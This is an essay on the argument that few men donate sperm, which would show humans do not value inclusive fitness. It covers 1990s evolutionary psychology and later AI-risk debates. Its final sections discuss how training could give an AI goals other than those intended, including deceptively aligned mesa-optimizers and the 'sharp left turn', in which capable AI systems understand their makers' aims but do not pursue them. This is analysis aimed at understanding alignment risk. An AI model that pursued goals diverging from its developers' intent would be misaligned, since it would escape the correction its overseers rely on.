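# The sperm-bank argument that humans do not value inclusive fitness

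## What the sperm-bank argument says, and what inclusive fitness is

The sperm-bank argument is that people do not value inclusive fitness, because very few men donate sperm. Natural selection favours traits that leave more copies of the underlying genes, so one might expect people to want to spread their genes. Donating seems to be an easy way for men to do so, since other people will bear, feed and bring up the children. In the 1990s evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of selection, used the rarity of donation against the idea that people strive for reproductive success. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence now use it as a precedent for a trained mind that does not want what its training selected for.

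In steps, the argument runs:

1. A man who valued his inclusive fitness (roughly, his success in getting copies of his genes into later generations, through his own children and through his relatives) would take cheap chances to raise it.
2. Donating sperm is such a chance.
3. Hardly any men take it.
4. So hardly any men value their inclusive fitness.

The argument focuses on men because egg donation is burdensome, requiring hormone injections and a surgical procedure. Step 1 depends on unstated conditions. The man must know that sperm banks exist and that donating would raise his fitness, and nothing he values more can stand in the way.

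A sperm bank collects semen from donors and supplies it to people who need a donor to have a child. The bank tests each applicant's semen and screens him for infections and inherited disease. If it accepts him, he comes in repeatedly over months to give samples, which the bank freezes. The sociologist Rene Almeling studied the American trade and found that donors clock in and out, staff check the quality of each sample, and the bank pays a man only when he produces one (BioEdge, *Sperm donors undervalued, says study*). Recipients choose among online profiles by height, weight, eye colour, athleticism and scores on the SAT, the American college-entrance test, according to an essay in Public Discourse (2013) that is hostile to the trade. A donor has no children through the bank unless a recipient picks him. If he is popular, the number he can have is usually capped by the bank's or the law's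 limit on how many families may use one donor.

### The queue claim and the price claim

Writers present the evidence for step 3 in two forms. The queue claim is that men who valued fitness would line up to donate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in American RadioWorks' *Genetic Mandate or Social Impulse?*, says they would be "lining up around the block". The price claim is that such men would pay to donate, whereas in fact the banks pay them. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on AI risk, makes this claim. Quillette's *Sage of Sex and Psyche* (2025), an obituary of the anthropologist Donald Symons, gives a joke version, observing that sperm banks do not suffer from "reverse embezzlement", meaning staff who smuggle their own sperm into the stock.

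The price claim is probably the better test of how rare a strong wish to spread one's genes is, because one donor can supply many families and a bank therefore needs few men. A small number of men with that wish could supply a bank for free, and if the wish were strong enough, the bank could charge them to donate. Banks generally pay donors, so it seems that not even that many such men exist, at least among those who would pass the screening.

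Still, a price is noisy evidence about motives. The money also buys punctual attendance over many months, and a man who would have donated for nothing will usually accept a cheque. Some banks don't pay at all. Bayes Business School's *Sperm banks recruit unpaid donors by playing into masculine stereotypes* describes banks that recruit donors by making donation feel like a confirmation of manhood. Unpaid donors weaken the price claim as a universal statement, but they don't support the idea that men want copies of their genes if they donate to feel manly.

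### Three conclusions that hide in one word

"Value" in step 4 can mean several things, and writers switch between them. The conclusion could be that people do not maximise their fitness, that they give it little weight, or, most drastically, that they do not care about it at all.

A fitness maximiser picks, from the options it knows of, the one it expects to raise its inclusive fitness most. One eligible man who knows that donating sperm would give him more descendants, has no better way to raise his inclusive fitness, and still doesn't donate is enough of a counterexample to show that people do not maximise fitness. The same point can be made without sperm banks. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, pointed out that most people in industrial societies deliberately have far fewer children than they know they could have, since they can see couples of ordinary means raising very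 large families. The AI researcher Nate Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, hopes it is uncontroversial that people regularly trade fitness off against other things. People who do so may still care a good deal about fitness.

How much it matters is a question of quantities. Suppose a man would put up with trouble worth *w* for each additional genetic child, that he expects *n* such children from donating, and that donating costs him *k* in time, discomfort and worry about the consequences. He donates if

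*wn* > *k*.

If he has thought about donating and decides not to, then *w* is at most *k*/*n*. Suppose the trouble of donating is equivalent to losing $5,000 and he can expect ten children. His refusal then means that he values an extra genetic child, brought up elsewhere, at no more than $500, which is very little. But if the bank will probably turn him down, so that he can expect only a tenth of a child, the upper limit rises to $50,000, and we can infer almost nothing from his refusal. If the bank offers a payment *p*, the limit drops to (*k* − *p*)/*n*, which is why it matters to the argument that banks pay.

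Refusing to donate cannot show that *w* is zero, because if donating has any downside for the donor, a small enough positive *w* is consistent with refusing. If Anyone Builds It does move from "less than maximal" to the claim that most people do not care about genetic fitness at all "in the deep sense", but it does so through a thought experiment about a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to every illness. It claims that most parents would eventually accept the treatment, though it allows that a handful of people may still care about their genes. This is a different argument from the one about sperm banks, and the drastic conclusion depends on it alone.

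### What inclusive fitness counts

In biology, fitness is the success in leaving offspring that an animal can be expected to have, not the number it actually has. Symons uses a definition from the biologist Alan Grafen, who ascribes fitness to a type of animal rather than to an individual, and measures it by how many offspring animals built that way can be expected to have. A man who dies childless in an accident at twenty may still have been of a type with high fitness.

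An individual's genes can reach the next generation through its offspring or through other relatives, who carry copies of them too. Relatedness, written *r*, is the probability that two individuals share a given gene by recent common descent. It is one half between parent and child and between full siblings, one quarter between half-siblings or between uncle and nephew, and one eighth between cousins. The definition specifies recent descent because any two humans share nearly all their DNA sequence, so relatedness has to measure similarity above that background. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* sets an individual's relatedness to itself at 1 and to a random member of the population at 0.

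The British biologist William Hamilton put the two routes together in 1964. Inclusive fitness, as Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, sets out Hamilton's idea, is a weighted sum of the effects on reproduction that an individual causes by its behaviour, and the weights are coefficients of relatedness. For a single action the change is

(change in own offspring) + *r*₁ × (change in first relative's offspring) + *r*₂ × (change in second relative's offspring) + …

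This formula weights a man's own children by 1, his relatedness to himself, and his full sister's children by one half, his relatedness to her. The weights could instead be each child's relatedness to the man, which is one half for his own children and one quarter for his sister's. Either way, an extra child of his own counts as much as two extra nieces or nephews.

A man's inclusive fitness counts only the effects he causes. If his sister would have had her three children anyway, they add nothing to it. If she had one of them because he paid her rent, that child counts at the reduced weight. So a man who helps his sister raise a larger family might be increasing his inclusive fitness without donating sperm, though he would need many extra nieces and nephews to match a successful donor.

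From the same accounting comes Hamilton's rule. A trait that costs its bearer *c* offspring and gives a relative *b* additional offspring will spread under natural selection if

*rb* > *c*.

Suppose an inherited tendency to help a full sister leaves the helper with one fewer child but lets the sister raise three more. Then *rb* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the helper's loss of 1, so the tendency spreads. For a half-sister, *rb* is ¼ × 3 = 0.75, which is less than 1, so the tendency does not spread.

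The rule against counting anything twice changes the result of this sum. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, show how with full siblings. If a helper gets credit both for the nieces and nephews it makes possible and for the extra children it has because its equally helpful siblings assist it, the condition comes out as *b* > *c*, when it should be *b*/2 > *c*. Help that gives a sibling one and a half extra children and leaves the helper with one fewer would then wrongly appear to meet the condition.

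Birch distinguishes Hamilton's rule, which concerns the spread of a trait through a population, from inclusive fitness, which is a property of an individual. Neither describes what organisms desire. Wild and West write that selection leads organisms to appear *as if* they were designed to maximise inclusive fitness (their italics). The sperm-bank argument is an objection to dropping the "as if" and claiming that humans actually value inclusive fitness.

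### Why a child whom strangers raise counts in full

Hamilton's wording can make it seem doubtful that a donor's child counts toward the donor's inclusive fitness. He instructed biologists to strip from an individual's fitness whatever is due to its social environment, and other people do all the work of raising a donor's child. Wild and West discuss a similar puzzle, in which a father can save only one of his two drowning children. He produced one unaided and the other with help from those around him. They show that he should not prefer the first child on the ground that others helped him produce the second. Hamilton's stripping removes only help that departs from the population average, and the father's choice cannot change the help he has already received. He is equally related to both children, so the effect on his inclusive fitness is the same whichever one he saves.

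A potential donor can reason in the same way, by comparing what happens if he donates with what happens if he does not. If he donates and a recipient picks him, a child with half his genes comes into existence. If he stays away, she probably picks another man, and a child exists who is no relation to him. His gain is one whole child. The stranger's child that never came to be has a relatedness of zero and costs him nothing. (Had her second choice been his brother, he would have lost a niece or nephew, and the gain would shrink by half.)

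Upbringing enters the calculation only through its effect on the child's survival and reproduction. If the donor's child does as well on both as a child he might have raised himself, the two count equally. If the expected number of grandchildren is a tenth lower, the donor's child counts nine tenths as much. But donating sperm demands far less of a man than raising a child, which takes most of two decades.

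People do not usually think about their children this way. The economist David Friedman says he has never donated sperm because he wants children of his to exist only if parents he considers suitable will rear them. A fitness maximiser would care about the parents' suitability only so far as it affected how many descendants he had.

### Adaptation, proxy and mismatch

Selection can build an animal that reproduces well without giving it any wish to reproduce. An adaptation is a trait that selection built because of what the trait did in past environments. Calling a trait an adaptation is therefore a claim about its history. Symons gives the example of the human taste for sugar, which is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone today.

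A proxy is something a creature wants that correlated with fitness under ancestral conditions. In *Against Nature*, Pinker names health, sex, friends and children among the things people enjoy whose pursuit tended to pass on genes. An animal could pass on its genes by pursuing these things without having any concept of a gene.

Mismatch is a difference between the conditions in which a motive evolved and those in which it now operates. Symons counts an environment as novel if even one feature to which the species is adapted is now outside that feature's long-term range. He cites the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who only recently gained access to tobacco and cannabis. These drugs act on brain chemistry that evolved without them. An ethnographer knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for a supply that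 lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up food and goods to smoke, although wealth among Efe men is associated with having wives.

A sperm bank is a novelty of this sort. For nearly all of human history men fathered children by having sex, so selection had no opportunity to favour a desire to donate sperm. Mismatch could explain why so few men donate. Whether they really pass up an easy chance to have children, as step 2 claims, is a separate question that depends on what banks require of applicants and how many they accept. The men who never apply are the test of that claim. Accepted donors can explain why they donated, which bears on how to interpret step 3. Donors who set out to have dozens of children show whether a man who wants descendants behaves as step 1 predicts, and whether what he wants is fitness. Fertility doctors, rulers and very rich men are the hardest test of the inference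 to step 4, because for them *k* was small and *n* could be very large, so a refusal would be the most informative.

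## The 1990s version: Pinker and Symons on minds that do not aim at fitness

Pinker brought up sperm banks in the late 1990s to argue against other Darwinians. Since the 1970s, some anthropologists and biologists had been studying whether people's behavior, such as whom they marry and whom they fight, raises their reproductive success. Some of them described people as striving, knowingly or not, to leave as many descendants as possible. Pinker and Symons thought that natural selection gave no reason to expect such striving, and that how people actually behave in ordinary life was evidence against it.

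### What the anthropologists claimed

In 1985, Paul Turke and Laura Betzig stated the view as a formal prediction that human behaviour will promote maximum reproductive success, through a person's descendants and other relatives. Researchers tested such predictions largely by counting children. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö of Amazonia, men who had killed had more children on average than men of similar age who had not. John and Stamati Crook compared Tibetans in polyandrous marriages, in which one woman has several husbands, with Tibetans in other marriages. They concluded that polyandry promoted fitness in some of the conditions Tibetans had recently faced. In a passage Symons quotes, they wrote that the central Darwinian prediction was that people are "endeavouring consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success".

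Robin Dunbar was more interested in how behaviour affects the spread of genes than in what motivates it, and he thought it a serious mistake to infer from these effects that genes determine behaviour. But he too suggested that a single "deep structure rule", such as maximising the number of offspring one rears to maturity, might underlie the variety of social systems.

The anthropologists had considered the obvious objections. They mostly denied that people pursue fitness consciously, and argued that people pursue it better when they don't know they are doing so. Richard Alexander, whose 1979 book *Darwinism and Human Affairs* was a founding text for the group, wrote that culture obviously does not track the interests of genes precisely. He claimed only that over history it had done so "much more closely than we might have imagined". He had earlier compared humans to domesticated animals,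 because both now live in surroundings very unlike those in which they evolved, and he allowed that in a new and fast-changing environment people might pursue surrogates for reproductive success. Symons also relays a crude point in Alexander's favour from his ally John Tooby, that people cannot have behaved too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because there are many more of them now than there were before it.

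Sperm banks are awkward for some of these claims and harmless to others. They count against the Crooks' prediction, and the word "unconsciously" doesn't rescue it, since a man with an unconscious drive to optimise his reproduction would presumably still feel drawn to donate, whatever reason he gave himself. Alexander could reply that he was talking about history and that sperm banks are too new to matter. A man who followed Dunbar's sample rule would have no reason to donate at all, because a donor does not rear the children. (He would still have to explain why he stopped at two of his own.)

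### Symons against counting children

Turke's *Which Humans Behave Adaptively, and Why Does It Matter?* (1990) defended the child-counting studies as a way of learning how the mind works. In reply, Symons distinguished adaptation from adaptiveness, which is whether a trait or habit raises reproduction today, and argued that measuring adaptiveness reveals very little about adaptations. Fever may be an adaptation against infection, yet the people with the highest fevers might have fewer children than people who were never infected. People who step out of the way of trucks probably leave more children than people who don't, but comparing the two groups' family sizes would be a hopeless way to find out how the brain detects an oncoming truck.

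He also complained that the studies did not test their own assumptions. Chagnon, for example, assumed that people learn and copy successful social strategies. Symons thought it a safe bet that Chagnon would not have concluded that people lack this ability if the killers had turned out to have no more children than anyone else.

Symons relied on an argument by Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides that a brain could not be a general-purpose fitness maximiser even in theory. Dunbar's rule, he wrote, would be like a chess program consisting only of the rule "win", which has a goal but no way of picking a move. Similarly, a man whose only instruction was to maximise his offspring could not work out from it what to eat or whom to trust. Nor could he learn by trial and error, because the effect of today's choice on the number of his grandchildren would not show for decades. His brain has to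 work with things it can detect now, such as sweetness or a rival's anger. Fitness maximising, Symons concluded, is "instantiated nowhere, neither in the design nor in the designer", the designer being natural selection, which has no goals. He disliked Turke's description of maladaptive behaviour in new environments as "off track" because he thought behaviour had never aimed at fitness.

The chess comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one Symons draws. A program with only the rule "win" cannot play, but working chess programs combine the aim of winning with many mechanisms for finding good moves. A mind could in principle also combine fitness as its highest goal with specialised mechanisms for pursuing it. Turke's proposal was similar. He suggested that consciousness, which lets people imagine scenarios and draws on more specific mechanisms, evolved to deal with new social conditions.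 The argument from design therefore rules out a mind that has *only* the goal of fitness. Finding out whether people have that goal alongside specialised mechanisms requires looking at how they behave when they can see a way to have more descendants.

Symons can cite the deliberately small families of industrial societies and still consistently dismiss child-counting. Almost any psychology could lead a man to have many children, so a high count is poor evidence for a particular one. Fitness maximising is easier to rule out, because it takes only one person knowingly refusing an extra child they could easily have. The number of children matters here only as a sign of what people knowingly choose.

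Sperm banks make this evidence cleaner. An anthropologist could answer Symons that parents with only two children can feed and educate them better and leave them more, and that two prosperous children may produce more grandchildren than eight poor ones. This objection doesn't apply to sperm donors, because other people pay for the upbringing and donating takes little away from any children the donor has at home.

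Tooby and Cosmides, in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, object to describing individuals as inclusive fitness maximisers because a genome contains sets of genes that benefit from different outcomes. A man's mitochondrial genes, for example, gain nothing from sperm donation, because children inherit theirs from the mother. This correction to the biology leaves the sperm-bank argument largely unaffected, since nearly all of a man's genes do stand to gain.

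### Pinker's queue and the people he leaves out of it

Pinker's remark about men lining up to donate sperm comes from a page in an American RadioWorks series on infertility. The page is undated but describes his 1997 book *How the Mind Works* as recent. Pinker did not think that the lengths to which infertile couples go show a built-in drive to bear children. He thought the main drive is for sex, and cited as evidence that men do not line up at sperm banks and that people eagerly use birth control, which lets them have sex without having children. He added that probably most people in American society decide to have fewer children than they could, while very few decide that they have no interest in sex.

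Pinker made the wider case in *Against Nature*, an essay in the October 1997 issue of *Discover* magazine. He called the theory that the brain is a fitness maximiser "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong". As evidence, he pointed out that people adopt unrelated children, take vows of celibacy, watch pornography when they could be looking for a mate, and forgo food to buy heroin. He considered two defences of the theory, that celibate people might use their free time to help raise many nieces and nephews, and that priests might have many secret affairs. He dismissed both as strained, judging their plausibility without giving figures.

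In the same essay, Pinker wrote that no human or animal really strives to spread its genes, except for a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen, the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners, and "other weirdos". Pinker's joke implies that a human mind can hold this goal, since a few people do. Symons's claim that the goal is instantiated nowhere can then apply only to the mental equipment that all humans share, not to what a particular person may come to want.

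It is also odd that Pinker listed the Nobel bank's donors but not the far more numerous ordinary ones. Presumably he thought the ordinary donors did it for the money. If so, he was relying on a view of each man's reasons, because donating alone didn't show a wish to spread one's genes. We should be equally cautious about concluding that men who don't donate lack that wish.

It is unclear who first used sperm banks to make this point. Symons's 1990 paper does not mention them. Pinker also wrote the Quillette obituary, where he makes the joke about reverse embezzlement while setting out Symons's reasoning, so the joke may go back to Symons. Symons published other papers on the misuse of Darwinism in 1987, 1989 and 1992, and Cosmides and Tooby published their paper on the general fitness maximiser in 1987, so an earlier printed version may well exist.

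The conclusion is older than Pinker's interview. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson wrote in 1988, in a passage reproduced in *Response to Buller*, that "no one imagines" fitness to be an overriding goal in any direct sense, although the Crooks came close to claiming this in print that same year. Daly and Wilson added that evolutionary psychology is not a theory of motivation. The philosopher David Buller, a critic of the field, found such denials peculiar because they reject only a single unconscious motive aimed at fitness. Buller has a point about Pinker, who rejects that motive and puts several others in its place.

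### How mismatch explains the missing queue

It seems strange that natural selection, which favors leaving descendants, produced men who don't much want them. Pinker's explanation, which writers on AI risk later adopted, starts from the fact that genes sit inside cells, where they cannot sense the world or move a muscle, so they cannot steer a man towards a good opportunity when one turns up. They can only influence how his brain grows, and therefore what he will enjoy and pursue.

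Which enjoyments spread depended on how people lived, and for 99 per cent of human existence, Pinker says, they lived in small nomadic bands of foragers. There, enjoying sex and loving one's children helped people pass on their genes even if they never thought about descendants. Pinker uses birds as an example. The linguist Derek Bickerton had written that birds who mate outside the pair usually aim to make babies, whereas human adulterers usually try to avoid them. Pinker replied that birds do not know that sex leads to babies and are not trying to make them. Like the adulterers, they want sex, and babies are the result.

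Technology has since removed the results that once followed from these motives, but the motives have stayed the same. Before photography, the sight of an attractive body meant that a real and probably fertile person was nearby. Before effective contraception, children were hard to postpone, and a man could use status and wealth to have more and healthier children. Selection works too slowly to have adapted the motives to the new conditions. Commercial sperm banks have existed for about two generations, while Hagen (2004), in *The Evolutionary Psychology FAQ*, gives 1,000 to 10,000 generations as the usual estimate of the time a useful mutation takes to arise and spread, which for humans is roughly 20,000 to 200,000 years. He predicts on this basis that people may have an innate aversion to snakes and spiders but not to cars, although cars now kill far more people.

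Pinker credits people with a drive for sex and an instinct to care for a baby once it is born. A sperm bank offers a man neither a partner nor a baby, only the outcome those motives used to bring about, which he does not want for its own sake. Mismatch thus explains why donation is rare. Pinker has described his own childlessness in the same way. In a film transcript published by Macmillan, the narrator remarks that he has not acted on "the most fundamental evolutionary urge". Pinker replies that he and others like him have not surmounted human nature. On his account, he had no such urge to resist, and contraception simply lets people satisfy their desires without the biological results.

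The sperm bank is an informative test of an evolved mind because it is new, though one might object that its novelty makes the test unfair. Among foragers, a man who wanted descendants would have behaved in much the same way as a man who wanted sex and loved his children, so an observer could not have told them apart. Their behavior differs only when someone invents a way of having descendants without sex or child-rearing. A man who wants descendants can use the new method, just as a man who wants to be in Rome will take a plane although his ancestors walked. Symons made a similar point about novel environments in general, which he called natural experiments. He thought that we may learn more about human appetite from the sugar, salt and fat in fast food than from the diets of hunter-gatherers.

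Pinker overstates the explanation in the Quillette obituary when he describes the absence of reverse embezzlement as "a necessary consequence" of evolutionary theory. Mismatch makes the absence unsurprising, but hardly necessary. Humans can plan and have long known that sex leads to babies, so people with a general wish for descendants might have had an advantage over people who only wanted sex. Pinker told American RadioWorks that such a desire was never needed, because sex produced the babies anyway. But a trait can spread without being needed, as long as it helps a little. The better reply is probably that the extra wish would have helped very little, since before contraception people who liked sex and looked after their children were already having about as many as they could raise.

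Mismatch also can't establish which motives people have. Pinker suggests in the interview that people want babies because they can reason, and predict that children will make them happy. Others might hold that humans evolved a desire for children of their own to bring up. Both views predict that men won't queue to donate sperm, because a donor gets no child to bring up. The absence of a queue is evidence against a desire for descendants as such, but it is little evidence either way about the desire to be a parent.

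### The mother who wants her own baby

Later in the same interview Pinker gives an example that seems to conflict with his earlier claim, in *Against Nature*, that our goals, conscious or unconscious, are "not about genes at all". He imagines a nurse telling a new mother that about a dozen babies have appeared in the last day or two, and asking whether she cares which one she gets. He thinks it obvious that people would care, even if they could not tell their own child from the others, because of "a deep-rooted idea of a child that is your flesh and blood".

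The mother may care about relatedness, or she may be attached to the baby she carried for nine months and would be attached to it whatever its genes. Pinker's example cannot separate these explanations, because the baby she carried also has her genes. Suppose instead that a fertility clinic mixed up two embryos, so that she and another woman gave birth to each other's genetic children. She will keep the baby she bore if only attachment matters to her, and ask to swap if only relatedness does. Many women would probably feel torn, which suggests that both matter. A father is a slightly better test, since he has not carried a baby. If he insists on his own baby before he has seen it, pregnancy cannot have created the bond, though he may be insisting on his wife's baby as much as on his own.

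There is some evidence from infertile people, who are far more likely to try medical treatment than to adopt. American RadioWorks reports that only about 11 per cent of them pursue adoption and that about half of those who adopt seek treatment first. Many say that before they could adopt, they had to grieve for the genetically related child they could never have. This grief is hard to explain if people want only a child to love. The preference for treatment is weaker evidence, because successful treatment also brings a pregnancy and a newborn, and some people may expect adoption to be harder than it is.

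If the mother does care about relatedness, then people care at least somewhat about genetic kinship, and Pinker's "not about genes at all" is too strong unless he means only that nobody thinks about DNA. But it doesn't follow that she wants to maximise her fitness, or even to have more children. Her preference is about which child she raises, given that she will raise one. The sperm bank tests whether a man wants more children of his to exist when he will raise none of them. A parent could care intensely about taking home the right baby and still value an extra genetic child raised elsewhere (*w* in the earlier inequality) at about zero.

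There is a good evolutionary reason for the two to differ. Parental care takes a lot of time and energy, and parents who give it to unrelated young lower their own fitness, which is presumably why penguins pick out their own chicks in colonies of seemingly identical ones. A preference that evolved to direct care gives a man no reason to donate sperm, since he won't raise the children. It might even deter him, because a man who feels strongly that a child of his is his own flesh and blood may dislike the thought of strangers raising it, as David Friedman does.

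## The argument in the debate over AI risk, 2022 to 2026

Pinker and Symons wanted to correct other Darwinians' picture of the human mind. Writers on AI risk accept the corrected picture and draw a lesson about machines from it. Natural selection shaped humans by one standard, how well their genes spread, but humans want sex, friends, music and status. Engineers also shape an AI system by a standard, usually a numerical score. If selection produced minds that don't want what it selected for, training may produce an AI that doesn't want what its makers intended, and a powerful AI of that kind could do great harm.

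### How selection resembles training

A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers mostly by gradient descent. A computer runs the network on some examples, scores the output, calculates which small change to each number would have improved the score, makes those changes and repeats. Training produces a set of numbers that scores well on the examples, but nobody writes a goal into the network, and sets of numbers that amount to quite different goals may score equally well on those examples.

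*Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a strawberry-picking robot that is rewarded whenever a strawberry lands in a metal bucket. If its trainers train it only on sunny days, when the bucket gleams, it may learn to throw strawberries at the brightest thing in sight, and so throw them at a streetlight in the evening. Sex was similarly tied to reproduction until contraception arrived. Alexander writes that knowing why he has a sex drive doesn't make him want to reproduce instead.

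He then admits that he does want children, simply because he likes kids. He doesn't think this hurts the argument, because he has no wish to "donate to hundreds of sperm banks" to spread his genes as widely as possible.

As the aside shows, the sperm-bank example distinguishes liking children from wanting one's genes to spread, and also helps to rule out ignorance as the reason men don't do more to spread their genes. The AI systems that most worry these writers would fully understand what their makers wanted and not care. A man who knows that donating would spread his genes, but goes to the cinema instead, shows the same indifference.

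The usual explanation of how selection produced such indifference comes from the 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI risk. The essay does not mention sperm banks. Yudkowsky points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Like Pinker, he thinks selection gave brains rewards for proxies for fitness, and he adds that it did so long before any animal could plan. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of those rewards. Selection only makes small changes, and adding a planner to the existing rewards was a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around fitness.

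Unlike Symons, Yudkowsky thinks that a general fitness maximiser could exist if it knew enough. It would not need hunger, because it would know that it had to eat in order to reproduce. Grandmothers of this kind would babysit until they consumed more than they contributed, and then kill themselves. Natural selection had no way to produce such a mind. Yudkowsky's position supports the AI argument better than Symons's does, because the argument would be much weaker if the goal that humans failed to acquire were impossible.

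In 2022 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added that as an AI becomes more capable, its abilities may carry over to new situations while its apparent good behaviour does not. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets out their reasoning in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). False beliefs lead to wrong predictions in any environment, and those failures push a mind towards better beliefs. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that happened to score well in training. Trying sperm donation would likewise correct a man's false beliefs about how it works, but if he already understands it and doesn't care, he has made no mistake for experience to correct.

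### Slam dunk or not: the Soares thread

People in the AI debate began discussing sperm banks in earnest in October 2022, in the comments under Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* on the forum LessWrong. Soares had made the uncontroversial claim that people trade fitness off against other things. He had also argued that the future would go badly if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness, though he acknowledged that this was more debatable.

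A commenter called TekhneMakre argued that people fail to maximise fitness, since sperm banks pay donors. He called this failure "extremely blatant" and nearly universal. He allowed that the banks might be paying for especially fertile men, but asked what fraction of men had even bothered to have their sperm tested.

Martin Randall had looked into the argument after seeing it on Astral Codex Ten, probably in Alexander's aside. He replied that banks reject most applicants, that recipients pass over many of the accepted donors, and that a donor's schedule of abstinence conflicts with looking for a partner. He still counted the rarity of donation as evidence against fitness maximising, but "not quite the slam dunk that it initially looks like". TekhneMakre granted these points but said the argument still felt like a slam dunk.

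Sperm banks accept few men, so any one man's failure to apply is weaker evidence that he does not value inclusive fitness. The low acceptance rate is a less effective objection to the remark about testing, because a man who badly wanted many descendants would want to know whether a bank would accept him, and a semen test takes much less effort than months of donating.

Randall also noticed that sperm donation is hard to explain under the rival theories. Yudkowsky holds that people have hundreds of small evolved drives, which can be used to explain almost any behaviour afterwards, but Randall could not see why a drive to help strangers would lead a man to give them sperm rather than bed nets. Under "shard theory", on which people learn their values in life from a few basic rewards, he could explain donation as a mix of wanting money, wanting to help and wanting babies, but he complained that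 the theory predicts very little. The sperm-bank observation therefore counts against one theory of what people want without favouring any particular replacement.

Other commenters extended the test to women. Thomas Kwa pointed out that the average woman who wants to raise fine children does not donate eggs, look for ways around the limits on egg donation, or get her male relatives to donate sperm. The last example is a strong one, and the only one in the thread that uses the "inclusive" part of inclusive fitness. Hardly any woman seems to have thought of asking a full brother to donate, even though she would only have to persuade him, and ten extra children of his would add as much to her inclusive fitness as five of her own.

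Shoshannah Tekofsky objected that some people she knew, mostly women, made all their major decisions with the quality and number of their children in mind. Rob Bensinger suggested a way to tell such parents from fitness maximisers. He noted that richer countries tend to have lower birth rates, so raising many poor children with few options might produce the most grandchildren. If that plan worked, a fitness maximiser would find it tempting, and it would be strange for one to recoil from it.

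One commenter offered a different defence, that a donor passes on his genes but loses the chance to pass on his ideas because strangers bring up the child. TekhneMakre answered that fathering the child raises genetic fitness whatever the child believes. Many fathers may well want to pass on their ideas, but if so, they want something besides the spread of their genes, which is the conclusion of the sperm-bank argument.

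### Pope and Payor on what selection could reach

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, accepted in the same thread that people don't maximise fitness, but argued that this tells us almost nothing about AI. Selection acts on genes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and not on the values a person forms over a lifetime. For selection to make people value inclusive fitness, they would have needed a concept of it, and ancestral humans had none. Pope compared instilling that value to steering a plane to a particular airport by adjusting only the shape of its fuselage at take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

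Pope argued that it would have been a remarkable coincidence if rewards that evolved among people with no concept of inclusive fitness had led their descendants to donate as much sperm as possible. He said gradient descent differs from evolution because it adjusts the network that does the thinking, and that network will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

James Payor disagreed about gradient descent. A network has no separate compartment for values that training could find and set. Training makes whatever small changes improve the score, and is as blind as selection to how the improvement comes about. He expected the result to be a tangle that later training doesn't tidy up. As possible evidence he mentioned that it is hard to teach a finished language model to fill a gap in the middle of a text, though easy if its makers train it to do so from the start. (This is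 evidence about a skill, and values might behave differently.)

Payor also doubted that ancestral people lacked the relevant concepts. He said they could surely think about having many descendants or a powerful family, and that he values some of these things himself. Pope replied that these concepts are similar to inclusive fitness but not the same, and that people do value them more than fitness itself. He added, as Symons had, that effects on fitness come too late for a brain to learn from them.

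Payor's second point is stronger than Pope allows. The wish for many descendants would be enough to make a man donate to a sperm bank, and he would need to know no biology beyond where babies come from. If the concept of having many descendants was available and selection still didn't attach a strong desire to it, the lack of a concept can't be the whole explanation of why men don't donate. Pope's remark about delay partly explains the rest. It is also somewhat reassuring about AI, since engineers can usually score an output at once.

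Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), develops the structural difference between selection and AI training. Selection is an outer process that tunes an inner one, learning within a lifetime. Each brain starts almost from scratch and takes billions of learning steps. It then dies, and selection takes a single step. Once culture let people pass on what they had learned, abilities that had previously died with each person began to accumulate, and human progress sped up sharply. AI training does not erase the network after every step. *A lens on the sharp left turn optimization slack* sums up Pope's view by likening AI training to one continuous lifetime.

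Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy and replaces it with a story in which an intelligent designer called Ev sets up the first humans as she likes, then goes away for 100,000 years. Unlike natural selection, Ev has intentions, and the danger comes from her absence. How worrying the story is therefore depends on how long future AIs will learn and act by themselves without people checking what they have come to want. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic. In his version, Ev might return to find that sperm banks offer an easy way to have descendants and that almost no one uses it.

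### Cannell and the success of the species

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell tried to use the analogy to support the opposite conclusion. He argued that selection's success should be measured by how well the species has done, and that there are more than ten thousand times as many humans as one would expect of a typical great ape. If intelligence regularly led animals to abandon reproduction, he argued, we might find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped having young, but we don't. He considered it irrelevant that most individuals fail to maximise their fitness, since selection works by trying many variants and discarding most of them. He added that some humans "rather obviously" do pursue fitness, and that the old nobility's talk of bloodlines looks close to that.

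TekhneMakre replied that selection doesn't favour whatever makes a species numerous. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals in the same population, and he described a gene that would spread even while it harmed everyone. Numbers make the point clearer. Let *p* be the share of the population that carries the gene, and suppose that

non-carriers leave 1.1 − 0.3*p* offspring each, and carriers leave 0.1 more,

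where one offspring each keeps the population steady. Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads. The population average is 1.1 − 0.2*p*, which drops below 1 once more than half the population carries the gene. From then on the species shrinks while the gene goes on spreading, until everyone has it and leaves 0.9 offspring.

Cannell answered that such a gene may fail in the long run, because groups that carry it die out, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure anyway. TekhneMakre accepted that selection between groups happens but thought it had contributed very little to the design of the human brain.

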